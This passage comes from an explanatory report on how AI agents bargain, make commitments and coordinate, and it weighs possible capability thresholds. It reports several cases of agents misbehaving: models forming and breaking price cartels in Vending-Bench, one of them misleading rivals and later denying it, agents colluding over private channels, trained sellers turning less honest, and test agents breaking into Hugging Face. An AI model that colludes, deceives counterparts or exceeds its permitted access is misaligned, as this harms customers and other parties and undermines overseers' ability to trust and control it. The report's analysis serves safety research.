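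Stronger models do not always claim more, though. Liang and Xu's experiment partly agrees with Anthropic's result, since replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the gain from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same GPT-5.2 seller. But when flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, Alibaba's Qwen was the weakest seller and kept only 27% of the gain, despite being highly capable. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 70% with Qwen, 50% with Google's models and 40% with OpenAI's. Some models may tend to favour buyers or sellers, which would be a propensity rather than a skill.

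The agents' patience, which their owners can set, had an even larger influence. Liang and Xu made some agents more patient than others by telling each how quickly gains would shrink with delay. A patient bargainer loses less by waiting and can hold out for better terms. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental design explained. People show a similar pattern. More patient buyers paid less in a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, cited in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026).

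Testing a model against itself does not measure claiming. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each buy and sell groceries with a copy of itself. Averaged over both roles, every model took about half of the available gain, with differences of no more than 0.01 between models. This was bound to happen, because whatever one copy wins the other loses. A claiming test needs a separate counterpart that is the same for every model tested.

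### Leaving the other side worse off than no deal

Weak agents sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than walking away, which in theory should never happen to a buyer who faces no threat. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.76% as a buyer and sold below cost at a rate of 7.91% as a seller. Some buyers paid more than the retail price after they revealed a generous budget early in the conversation and the seller based its offers on it.

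A better bargainer can make such losses more common. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its own share of the gain. With one of two training methods, the trained seller raised the average price by 47% of the joint gain, equivalent to about $19 on the bicycle. The average price then exceeded what the goods were worth to the buyer, so an untrained buyer typically lost money. Another model, which graded the conversations, also rated the seller as less honest after training.

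After Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself, it closed fewer deals. In one version of the test, the seller's gain rose by 15% of the available total while the buyer's fell by 22%. The joint gain therefore shrank, but a developer who tracked only the seller's profit would have recorded an improvement. The study tested only one small model, with its reasoning turned off, on trades of goods such as rice and soap.

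Dishonesty alone does not make a good bargainer. Before any training, all five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared tended to mislead the other side when they had private information, but this did not get them better deals. When the seller knew the buyer's limit and the buyer did not know the seller's, the buyer got more than half of the gain with every model, and 69% with Claude Opus 4.7, although theory predicts that the seller will do better. The uninformed side opened with an extreme offer, and the informed side made concessions towards it. A dishonesty score would therefore be a bad substitute for a measure of how well a model claims gains.

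None of these experiments gave an agent a way to harm the other side if the talks failed, so none measured extraction in the sense of the bicycle example. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues came closest, because some of its simulated restaurants falsely warned customers about contamination at nearby competitors or used a fake emergency alert saying that the competitors were under investigation. Such a warning changes only what the customer expects to get elsewhere, whereas a real threat could change what the customer would actually get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to the manipulation in this experiment, but GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the business responsible.

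Some evidence suggests that older models had trouble using a good disagreement point. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternative to a deal was and how much time pressure it faced. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and the models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. The models included the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, so the result is limited evidence about newer ones. A model that failed to use its own advantages would probably be poor at exploiting a threat, but this weakness may not last.

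### What a bargaining threshold could measure

A developer who wanted a bargaining threshold could base it on claiming. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use a suitable measure, the seller's advantage, which is the seller's gain minus the buyer's. The seller who added lights and a lock has an advantage of $0, because both sides gained $30. The seller who haggled to $90 has an advantage of $20, and the one who threatened a $60 loss has $60. For a buyer, the sign is reversed. Each agent should play both roles, so that a model that habitually favours buyers does not get credit for skill.

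Human performance could set the threshold, as it often does for biology. Experienced human negotiators would bargain with a fixed set of counterparts, and a model would cross the threshold if its average advantage against those counterparts exceeded the human average.

A second measure could be how often the counterpart ends up below its original disagreement point, the one it had before the agent made any threat. Only this measure separates the large threat from hard haggling, and it would also detect a seller that exploits a weak model's mistakes. To include threats, the testers would have to give agents something to threaten with, such as the power to cancel an existing order. Otherwise, a model that is excellent at extraction could get the same score as one that can only haggle.

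Liang and Xu also propose a capability threshold, but their safeguard applies to models below it. They recommend an automatic profit check for these models because the weakest tier so often agreed to contracts that lost money. The usual bargaining threshold would trigger safeguards only for strong models, so it would not protect a user with a weak agent. The profit check could also protect that user from a strong counterpart, since it works regardless of why the contract is bad.

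Any such threshold would also depend on how testers prompted the model. Inject+Voss and agents that claimed far less all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a test with one plain prompt could miss most of what a determined user would get from the model. Testers would have to try many prompts and use the best result.

These experiments also do not establish how much an agent could claim from a person, because almost all of the results come from agents bargaining with other agents. Vaccaro and colleagues had 259 people negotiate with agents from their competition, but they report a comparison of how people and agents felt about the negotiations, not of how much money either side made.

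Finally, a measure of one side's advantage over the other leaves out everyone else, such as the customers of the two bakeries that kept the price of bread high.

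## How commitment skill serves promises and threats

In the bicycle sale, a threat raised the price only because the buyer believed it. Promises depend on belief in the same way. A buyer who offers to pay on Friday can take the bicycle home on Wednesday only if the seller trusts him to come back with the money.

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments dual-use. For example, people can more safely confide in an AI system that has bound itself to erase any private information it receives. But the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could leave people unable to call off a commitment when the stakes are high.

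### What makes a commitment credible

Agents can make their commitments credible through reputation, contracts, delegation, hardware, or source code that others can read.

Reputation works when future dealings are worth more than the gain from one broken promise. Suppose Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each stops cooperating for good once the other defects. By defecting, Row gets 5 instead of 3 in the current round, but only 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If the probability of another round is always δ, cooperating pays as long as

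3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. *CoopEval (2026)*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, notes that the players must not know when the game will end, because nobody has a reputation to protect in the last round. Reputation is also a weak device for an agent whose owner can restart it under a new name.

A contract can penalise a broken promise immediately. If Row and Column sign one that makes anyone who defects pay the other 3, Row gets 3 by cooperating, whatever Column does, and at most 2 by defecting. Courts enforce such contracts between people, but an agent's signature counts only to the extent that the agent can bind its owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) rates smart contracts as more promising in the short term. These are programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) that can move money automatically when set conditions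 are met. They can enforce only what a blockchain can carry out, so one could release the payment for a bicycle but not deliver the bicycle.

Delegation gives the decision to someone with fixed instructions or different incentives. A salesman who has no authority to sell a car for less than $9,000 is hard to bargain down, even if the dealer would have accepted less. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, because they can act on conditions too complex for an ordinary contract.

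Hardware can remove the choice. A shop with a time-locked safe cannot hand over the cash inside at night, whatever a robber threatens. Finally, a software agent can show others the program that will make its decisions, but this works only if they can verify that the agent will run that program.

### The same device in a promise and in a threat

An unconditional commitment binds an agent regardless of what others do, while a conditional one depends on what they do. Row's commitment to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates is conditional, and it raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3.

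Suppose a threatener demands 4 from a target, who can pay or refuse. If the target refuses, the threatener can carry out a threat that costs the target 10 and the threatener 1. The result depends on who has made a binding commitment.

| Who is committed | What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The target refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The threatener, to punish refusal | The target pays | 4 | −4 |
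| The target, to refuse | The threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Both | The threatener carries out the threat | −1 | −10 |

If the threatener has not committed to carrying out its threat, the target has no reason to pay. After a refusal, the threatener would lose 1 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing, so it would not act, and the target can work this out in advance. If the threatener has committed, the target loses 4 by paying and 10 by refusing, so it pays.

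An automatic program could enforce Row's promise by returning Row's deposit when Row cooperates. With different instructions, the same program could enforce the threat by publishing stolen files unless a payment arrives. Both commitments are conditional and work by changing what the other side expects. But Row's promise raises the joint payoff from 2 to 6, whereas a successful threat only moves 4 from the target to the threatener.

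The threat does not have to be certain to work. If the target thinks the threatener will carry it out with probability r, it expects to lose 10r on average by refusing, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.4. A commitment device that works half the time is therefore enough for extortion in this game.

The target's best defence is an early, public and unconditional commitment to refuse. A threatener who knows about it can only lose by making a threat. But if the threatener has already committed to carrying out the threat, both sides get their worst outcome, −1 and −10.

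### Programs that can read each other

Source code offers a way to make conditional commitments without a court or a shared future. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out the idea of program equilibrium. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses the move. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

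*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Each program finds that the other is a copy and cooperates, so both players get 3. If Column submits a different program, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, which makes this pair of programs an equilibrium.

The program is brittle, because a single extra space in one copy would make both players defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites later work on programs that cooperate if they can prove certain facts about the other program, or if the two are similar enough. Readable code can also make a threat credible, because the target can see that the threatener's program will punish a refusal.

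### War as a failure to commit

War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states may still fight because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to keeping a settlement.

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is rearming, so A's chance next year will be only 0.3. For simplicity, assume the territory yields nothing before then.

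A war today is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and 20 to B. If B offered A a share worth 65 and kept 35, both would do better than by fighting. But next year a war would be worth 60 to B, so B could demand at least that much and leave A with 40 or less. A foresees this, so it attacks now. If B could commit to keeping the original division, there would be no reason to fight.

On this account, better commitment skill would prevent some wars by binding a party that will be strong later, which is also the party most likely to want to escape the commitment.

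### Commitment races

Fearon's countries fight because they cannot bind themselves, but agents that can easily bind themselves may also end up in conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same, in which case they crash. This is a commitment race, in which each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

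The threat game has the same structure. If the threatener always checks whether the target has committed to refuse, the target has a good reason to commit. A threatener who commits without looking removes that reason. If the threatener thinks there is a probability q that the target has already committed, committing gains the threatener 4 with probability 1 − q and loses it 1 with probability q, an average of 4 − 5q. This is positive when q is below 0.8, so a threatener could rationally take a large risk of a collision in which the target loses 10.

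In its agenda for research on commitments, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes a version involving two AIs. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might therefore lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

Each AI could add an escape clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but the Center points out that this may fail, because an AI known to back down gives the other a reason to demand more.

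*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can happen even when programs can read each other perfectly. In a version of the paper's example, Ann and Ben send AI assistants to agree on one of three meeting times. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

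Suppose Ann thinks that Ben's program will probably stick to slot 2 but switch to slot 1 against any program that always chooses slot 1. Her best reply is a program that always chooses slot 1. If Ben thinks the same about Ann's program, with the slots reversed, he submits one that always chooses slot 2, and they never meet. Both programs work as intended, but the owners fail to meet because each was wrong about the other.

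A faster or more reliable commitment device would not fix this and could make it worse. Quicker verification would help in the Center's example, because either AI could then see the other's commitment before making its own. An agent's ability to commit and its ability to verify others' commitments can therefore have opposite effects on the risk of a collision.

### Bargaining as before, with less at stake

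Some commitments reduce the damage from failed threats and incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced one kind, the safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they do not have to predict what would have happened or agree on what is fair.

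In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. An armed country can overrun an unarmed one, so both commissions will arm. This leaves four possible outcomes, with Aliceland's payoff first:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
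| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war that costs each of them 3. Neither government knows how likely this is.

The governments now instruct their commissions to stay unarmed and to treat two competing demands as if the result were still worth −3 to each country. In reality, when both countries are unarmed, competing demands do not lead to war, and each country gets 1.

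The commissions therefore face the same table as before and should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each now makes an unarmed demand, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got before. For instance, if each commission would have made a demand a quarter of the time, there would have been a war one time in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

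The instructions have to be conditional, because if Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army. Each government therefore tells its commission to follow the new instructions only if the other has given matching ones, and otherwise to make an armed demand. As in program equilibrium, neither side then gains by cheating.

The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the same idea to threats through what it calls surrogate goals. Before any threat arrives, the target takes on an extra goal, such as preserving a worthless file. The target must be just as likely to give in to a threat against the file as to a threat against something it really values. If deleting the file is slightly easier for the threatener than carrying out the original threat, the threatener will threaten the file instead.

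In the threat game, the target would still give up 4 as often as before, but if it refused, it would lose only the file instead of 10. Surrogate goals make failed threats less destructive without making extortion less profitable. They also require considerable commitment skill, because the threatener has to believe that the target truly minds losing the file.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change how the commissions play. These assumptions are standard in game theory, but Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that they can fail if the commissions can make further commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. This is a serious limitation for AI agents with strong commitment skills, which are the most likely to make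 further commitments.

They also assume that the commissions play two games the same way if the payoffs have the same structure. People often do not, because labels can affect their choices. For example, two strangers trying to meet in a city may both pick its most famous landmark. An AI commission might likewise demand the desert more often after reading that no army is involved, even if its instructions give a clash the same value of −3.

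Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner provide some indirect evidence on labels. They asked models to predict from source code whether a program would keep cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the original programs and 84.2% of the programs after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Labels therefore made little difference to how well o4-mini understood a strategy, but they might still affect which strategy it would choose. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model both versions of the desert game and comparing how often it makes a demand.

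Even if both assumptions hold, agents may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs with a fallback. Ann's and Ben's programs would make their usual demands, but if the demands clashed and both programs named slot 3 as the fallback, Ann and Ben would meet in slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players prefer to include such a fallback under certain assumptions about beliefs, including that nobody expects others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

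The Center on Long-Term Risk questions these assumptions about beliefs and warns that agents may demand more once they know that a clash will be less costly. In Ann and Ben's game, insisting on slot 1 without a fallback risks leaving Ann with nothing. With a fallback, she gets at least 1 by insisting, which is as much as she would get by giving way. If Ben reasons the same way, they will always end up in slot 3 with a total of 2, even if one of them would previously have given way for a total of 4. The improvement is safe only if the demands stay the same, which is why Oesterheld and Conitzer's commissions must keep valuing a clash at −3.

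The parties also need to trust each other's instructions. The Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* acknowledges that the transparency this requires could also make aggressive commitments more credible. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding approach, in which others can verify commitments only afterwards.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) examines how often these improvements are available. In its approach, players commit to what each result of a symbolic game will mean in the real one, then play the symbolic game, for instance by writing their moves on paper. In tests on 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes, safe improvements were more common and larger when players could also commit to destroying some of their own payoff or,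 especially, to paying each other.

Adding an outsider makes them possible in almost any game where the players' interests are not directly opposed. Suppose each driver in Chicken gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, both swerve in reality, and then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff for the written choices. If both wrote "dare", together they must pay an outsider 24, which lowers their joint payoff from 6 to −18.

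The outsider buys the right to this money in advance. If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers share the price, and the incentives in their written game stay the same. If the outsider pays the full value, the drivers' average joint payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most they could achieve.

Players often have more than one safe Pareto improvement available and may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because payments gave the players more ways to divide the gains. Safe Pareto improvements can therefore make a conflict less damaging and still leave the players with a bargaining problem.

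Safeguards could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center gives the example of a developer who forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, which would leave the AI unable to adopt one if the humans were dead or out of reach. It suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. A developer would have good reason to hesitate, because a model could invoke the exception to change its values for other purposes.

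### What models do with promises

Most of the available tests measure whether models keep promises when nothing forces them to. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had nine models play six one-off games in groups of three to five. The researchers assigned each model an announcement, showed it what the other players had announced, and let it choose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

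That figure is a poor measure of commitment skill because the models did not choose their promises, faced no penalty for breaking them, and would never meet the other players again. In some of the games, breaking a promise could benefit everyone. The result still suggests that an agent's promise alone is poor evidence of what it will do.

*When Agents Lie* (2026), a later experiment by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, made it possible for reputation to affect behaviour. Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds, wrote their own announcements, and rated how much they trusted one another after every round. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 broke their announcements between 0% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the model and the game. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the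 rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. In a game where an agent had to volunteer to take a loss, GPT-5.2 became less reliable over time.

Agents that often broke promises did not always harm each other. In the restaurant game, both Llama and GPT-5.2 agents broke their word more than 96% of the time. The Llama agents said they would order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which gave them an average payoff of 2.99. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals and averaged 2.00. A threshold based on the rate of broken promises would have treated the two groups alike.

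The same experiment provides some evidence on whether models recognise one another's commitments. When the researchers mixed models from different companies, some treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A model that takes promises seriously can evidently lose out to one that does not, even without a deliberate attempt to exploit it.

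Models can also promise to do things they cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines replies that rely on a capability the agent lacks. For example, an agent with no memory between conversations might promise to check on an order the next day. A model that often does this has poor commitment skill, even if it sounds sincere.

*CoopEval* is one of two other projects that come closer to testing binding commitments. It has language-model agents design contracts, or mediators that act on their behalf, and then vote on which one to use. This tests whether agents can find a useful commitment when they have a working way to make it binding.

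Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's prediction test used 239 programs to assess the ability to read a commitment in code. But the test counted a program as cooperative if it cooperated for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Programs that cooperate unconditionally and programs that retaliate against defection both meet this criterion. A high score therefore does not show that a model can tell conditional commitments from unconditional ones, the distinction that matters most in a single prisoner's dilemma.

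In another experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other, and each agent could read the code its opponent had submitted in the previous round. Agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code but did not do much better than their opponents. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, so the result does not show whether a stronger model could exploit a weaker one in this way.

The evidence on threats is even thinner. Shi and colleagues' agents had no way to bind themselves in either experiment, and none of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games involved a demand backed by a costly threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Its researchers' anecdotal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

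A more informative test would give a model a working commitment device and have it play the prisoner's dilemma, both sides of the threat game, and a game in which players can commit to incompatible demands. Testers would need to report the results for each game separately, because a single average, like a bargainer's profit, would not distinguish creating gains from extracting them.

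## How coordination skill serves teamwork and collusion

A commitment binds one agent, but many jobs need several agents to coordinate their actions. Coordination usually has four parts: a shared goal or convention, either a message channel or a common expectation of what each agent will do, a division of work, and a way to deal with members who defect.

### A repair crew and a cartel

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a street. Two electrical firms could each work alone, but they earn 20 more in total if they form one crew, because they share tools and never repeat each other's work. The residents get their power back a day earlier, which is worth 5 to them.

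A month later, the same firms agree to stop competing for ordinary rewiring jobs. They again earn 20 more between them. This time their customers lose 30, of which 20 comes from higher prices and 10 from going without work they would have bought at the old price.

| Part of coordination | Repair crew | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal or convention | Restore power to the whole street | Keep the price of rewiring high |
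| Channel or common expectation | A radio, or the habit of starting at the substation | A phone call, or the habit of matching the other firm's price list |
| Division of roles | One firm digs, the other joins cables | One firm takes the north of the town, the other the south |
| Enforcement | A firm that skips a shift gets no share of the next contract | A firm that undercuts sets off a price war |
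| Joint gain of the two firms | 20 | 20 |
| Gain or loss of everyone else | +5 | −30 |
| Total | +25 | −10 |

As with the bakeries and the fishing crews, the joint gain does not distinguish teamwork from collusion. Counting missed messages or duplicated jobs would not help either, because a cartel can coordinate as well as a crew.

### Higher prices without a conversation

Agents that share an expectation can coordinate without a communication channel. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in oligopolies (markets with only a few sellers). The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes that study as one of autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning high prices that come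 from the algorithms rather than from a human plan.

Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. A seller has a reason not to cut its price if it expects its rival to respond with a cut of its own. If both sellers expect this, fear of a price war keeps prices high without an agreement, a communication channel or any other means of enforcement.

These results are weak evidence of coordination skill. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions had a large effect on how far prices rose, so a score would depend on the prompt, as it does for bargaining. Much simpler programs can also reach prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion* cites earlier work in which pricing programs with no grasp of language learned to do so by trial and error. A capability threshold for coordination would presumably never apply to such programs.

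Agents can also collude by dividing up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested this with Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose how much to sell and total supply determines the price. When several products were on sale, the language-model agents divided the market between them.

Two firms can earn more by dividing markets between them than by competing. For example, suppose both can sell grain in two towns. In each town, the price in dollars per tonne is 12 minus the number of tonnes on sale, and for simplicity the grain costs nothing to produce. If both firms compete in both towns, each does best by bringing 4 tonnes to each town. The price is then $4, and each firm earns $16 per town, or $32 in all. If each firm sells only in a different town, it does best by bringing 6 tonnes there. The price is then $6, and each firm earns $36.

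The firms gain $8 between them. The customers lose $28 altogether, because their benefit, which is what the grain is worth to them minus what they pay, falls from $32 to $18 in each town.

Firms can also split a market without colluding. If each town were much closer to one firm than to the others, that firm might serve the town alone under ordinary competition, which would save on transport. To tell specialisation from collusion, a tester has to compare the prices with those that competing firms would charge.

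### Cartels among vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests agents by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models each manage a vending machine at the same location and try to end up with the most money. Unlike agents in a pure pricing experiment, they can email one another.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price cartel there. Inc. identifies the rivals as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about the Claude models, all three agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3 and quotes Opus 4.6's response, "My pricing coordination worked!"

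Opus 4.6 also did much besides coordinate. *Futurism* reports that it directed competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals in trouble. Its final balance would therefore be a poor measure of how well it coordinated, because it combined money from the cartel with money from misleading the cartel's members.

A single case does not show how often a model will do this, but a later report gives counts. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference is suggestive at best, because two models equally likely to form cartels would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

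Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. This may explain part of the gap, because a model that writes more has more chances to propose a deal. But the share of Fable 5's emails devoted to coordination was also more than twice as high. Both figures measure propensity rather than skill, so Opus 4.8 might have been just as good at running a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and that it also made less money.

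Holding a cartel together takes more than proposing one. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

The arithmetic of the offer helps to explain the betrayal. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly if prices are equal. A seller who keeps to the agreement sells 30 bottles at a profit of $0.65 each and makes $19.50 a day. One who undercuts by a cent sells all 90 at a profit of $0.64 and makes $57.60. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for good, the cheat makes nothing after the first day. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let δ be the probability of another day. Keeping the agreement then pays as long as

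19.50/(1 − δ) ≥ 57.60

which means δ must be at least about 0.66. (In the actual test, a seller could run out of stock, which makes undercutting less profitable than this.) A repair crew faces the same problem when one member can skip a shift and still get paid.

Broken agreements were common in these tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT two and Kimi one. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each model made, since a model that made no truces would have none to break. Still, they suggest that these agents were better at starting cartels than at maintaining them.

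Customers benefit when a cartel enforces its agreements poorly, because the cartel is more likely to collapse, which brings prices down. A repair crew with the same weakness would leave the street dark. An agent that learns to keep its agreements would therefore become both a better colleague and a more dangerous cartel member.

*TechRepublic* reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The model later moved towards similar arrangements anyway, including proposals to split up the products or set minimum prices.

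### A private channel between teammates

Collusion is harder to define among teammates, who are supposed to cooperate, than among owners of competing vending machines, whose cooperation is immediately suspicious. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that allocated software tasks, transferred patients and supplies between hospitals, or scheduled meetings. In each setting, the agents discussed their plans over several rounds and then chose their actions. The researchers could calculate the best result that the team could have achieved.

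Their main measure is regret, the reward that was available but that the agents failed to get. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by acting differently while everyone else did the same. To find out whether a small group benefits at the expense of the team, the researchers compare averages:

coalition advantage = average regret outside the group − average regret inside the group

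If two insiders each miss out on 0.1 and the other agents miss out on 0.3, the coalition advantage is the difference, 0.2. In a second measure, another language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which everyone shared a public one. In one condition, the two agents had only their normal cooperative instructions. In the other, the researchers told them to maximise their own combined reward.

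| Result with a private channel, 19 models | Normal instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 models | 15 models |
| Collusion rating of messages rose by at least 1 | 2 models | 15 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being asked, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence for that. If the private channel had no effect, chance alone would still raise the advantage in 11 or more models about a third of the time. Chance would produce a count of 15 or more, as in the other column, only about 1% of the time, but the agents in that column had instructions to favour themselves.

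The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. A pair that talks more will probably plan better, and its results may improve even if neither member wants to take advantage of the others.

Messages that arrange teamwork and messages that arrange collusion can both set a goal and divide the roles. In a simulated classroom, an agent with normal instructions privately told another which poster task it would take, and suggested that they avoid duplicates and cover more ground. An agent instructed to favour itself and its partner proposed, through the same kind of channel, that the others do the heavy poster work while it pranked the teacher and its partner provided support.

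In what Nakamura and colleagues call collusion on paper, agents agreed on a collusive plan and then often chose actions that did not carry it out. In the software setting, some colluding agents claimed authority over their colleagues or traded favours with them. In the worst cases, these tactics raised the colluders' own regret to more than two and a half times its previous level. The colluders had a shared goal and a way to communicate, but they had not divided the roles, so they all went for the same attractive task.

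An agent's position also mattered a great deal. In the hospital setting, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably got what they wanted, while groups made up only of departments often failed. When the researchers told groups to damage the team's overall result regardless of the consequences, those with the supply agent raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.3, where 0 is the best possible result. Comparable groups of departments reached between 0.13 and 0.2 with GPT models and only 0.07 with Kimi K2. A single coordination score for a model would miss this effect, because control of the supplies is an affordance of the agent's role.

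### What coordination adds to a joint task

The same experiments provide some evidence of beneficial coordination. Hospital teams with ordinary instructions came close to the best available allocation, with an overall regret of about 0.04 to 0.09. Their task resembles the repair crew's. Each agent knows things the others do not, supplies are limited, and the patients, who take no part in the discussion, presumably benefit from a better plan.

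However, Nakamura and colleagues did not compare these teams with agents who could not communicate at all, so the low regret may be partly due to an easy task. Measuring what coordination contributes requires a comparison like the one in the Shanghai laboratory's fraud simulation, where agents worked with and without the ability to plan together. If a hospital team's regret rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when it lost its communication channel, communication would account for the difference of 0.2.

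Groups that quietly favoured themselves did not always harm the team. When a group that included the supply agent tried to improve its own results without being noticed, the team's overall regret stayed in the same range of 0.04 to 0.09. Any loss to the other agents was too small or too evenly offset to affect the total. These groups would have passed a teamwork test based on overall results, so a tester would have to look at each agent's share to notice them.

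There is less evidence for the benefits of coordination skill than for its harms, partly because safety researchers tend to look for harm. Developers build teams of agents because they expect better work from them, but they have few measurements of how much teamwork would be lost to a coordination safeguard.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be working alone coordinated on a larger scale than any of these experiments had tried. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning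 and collaboration* (2026).

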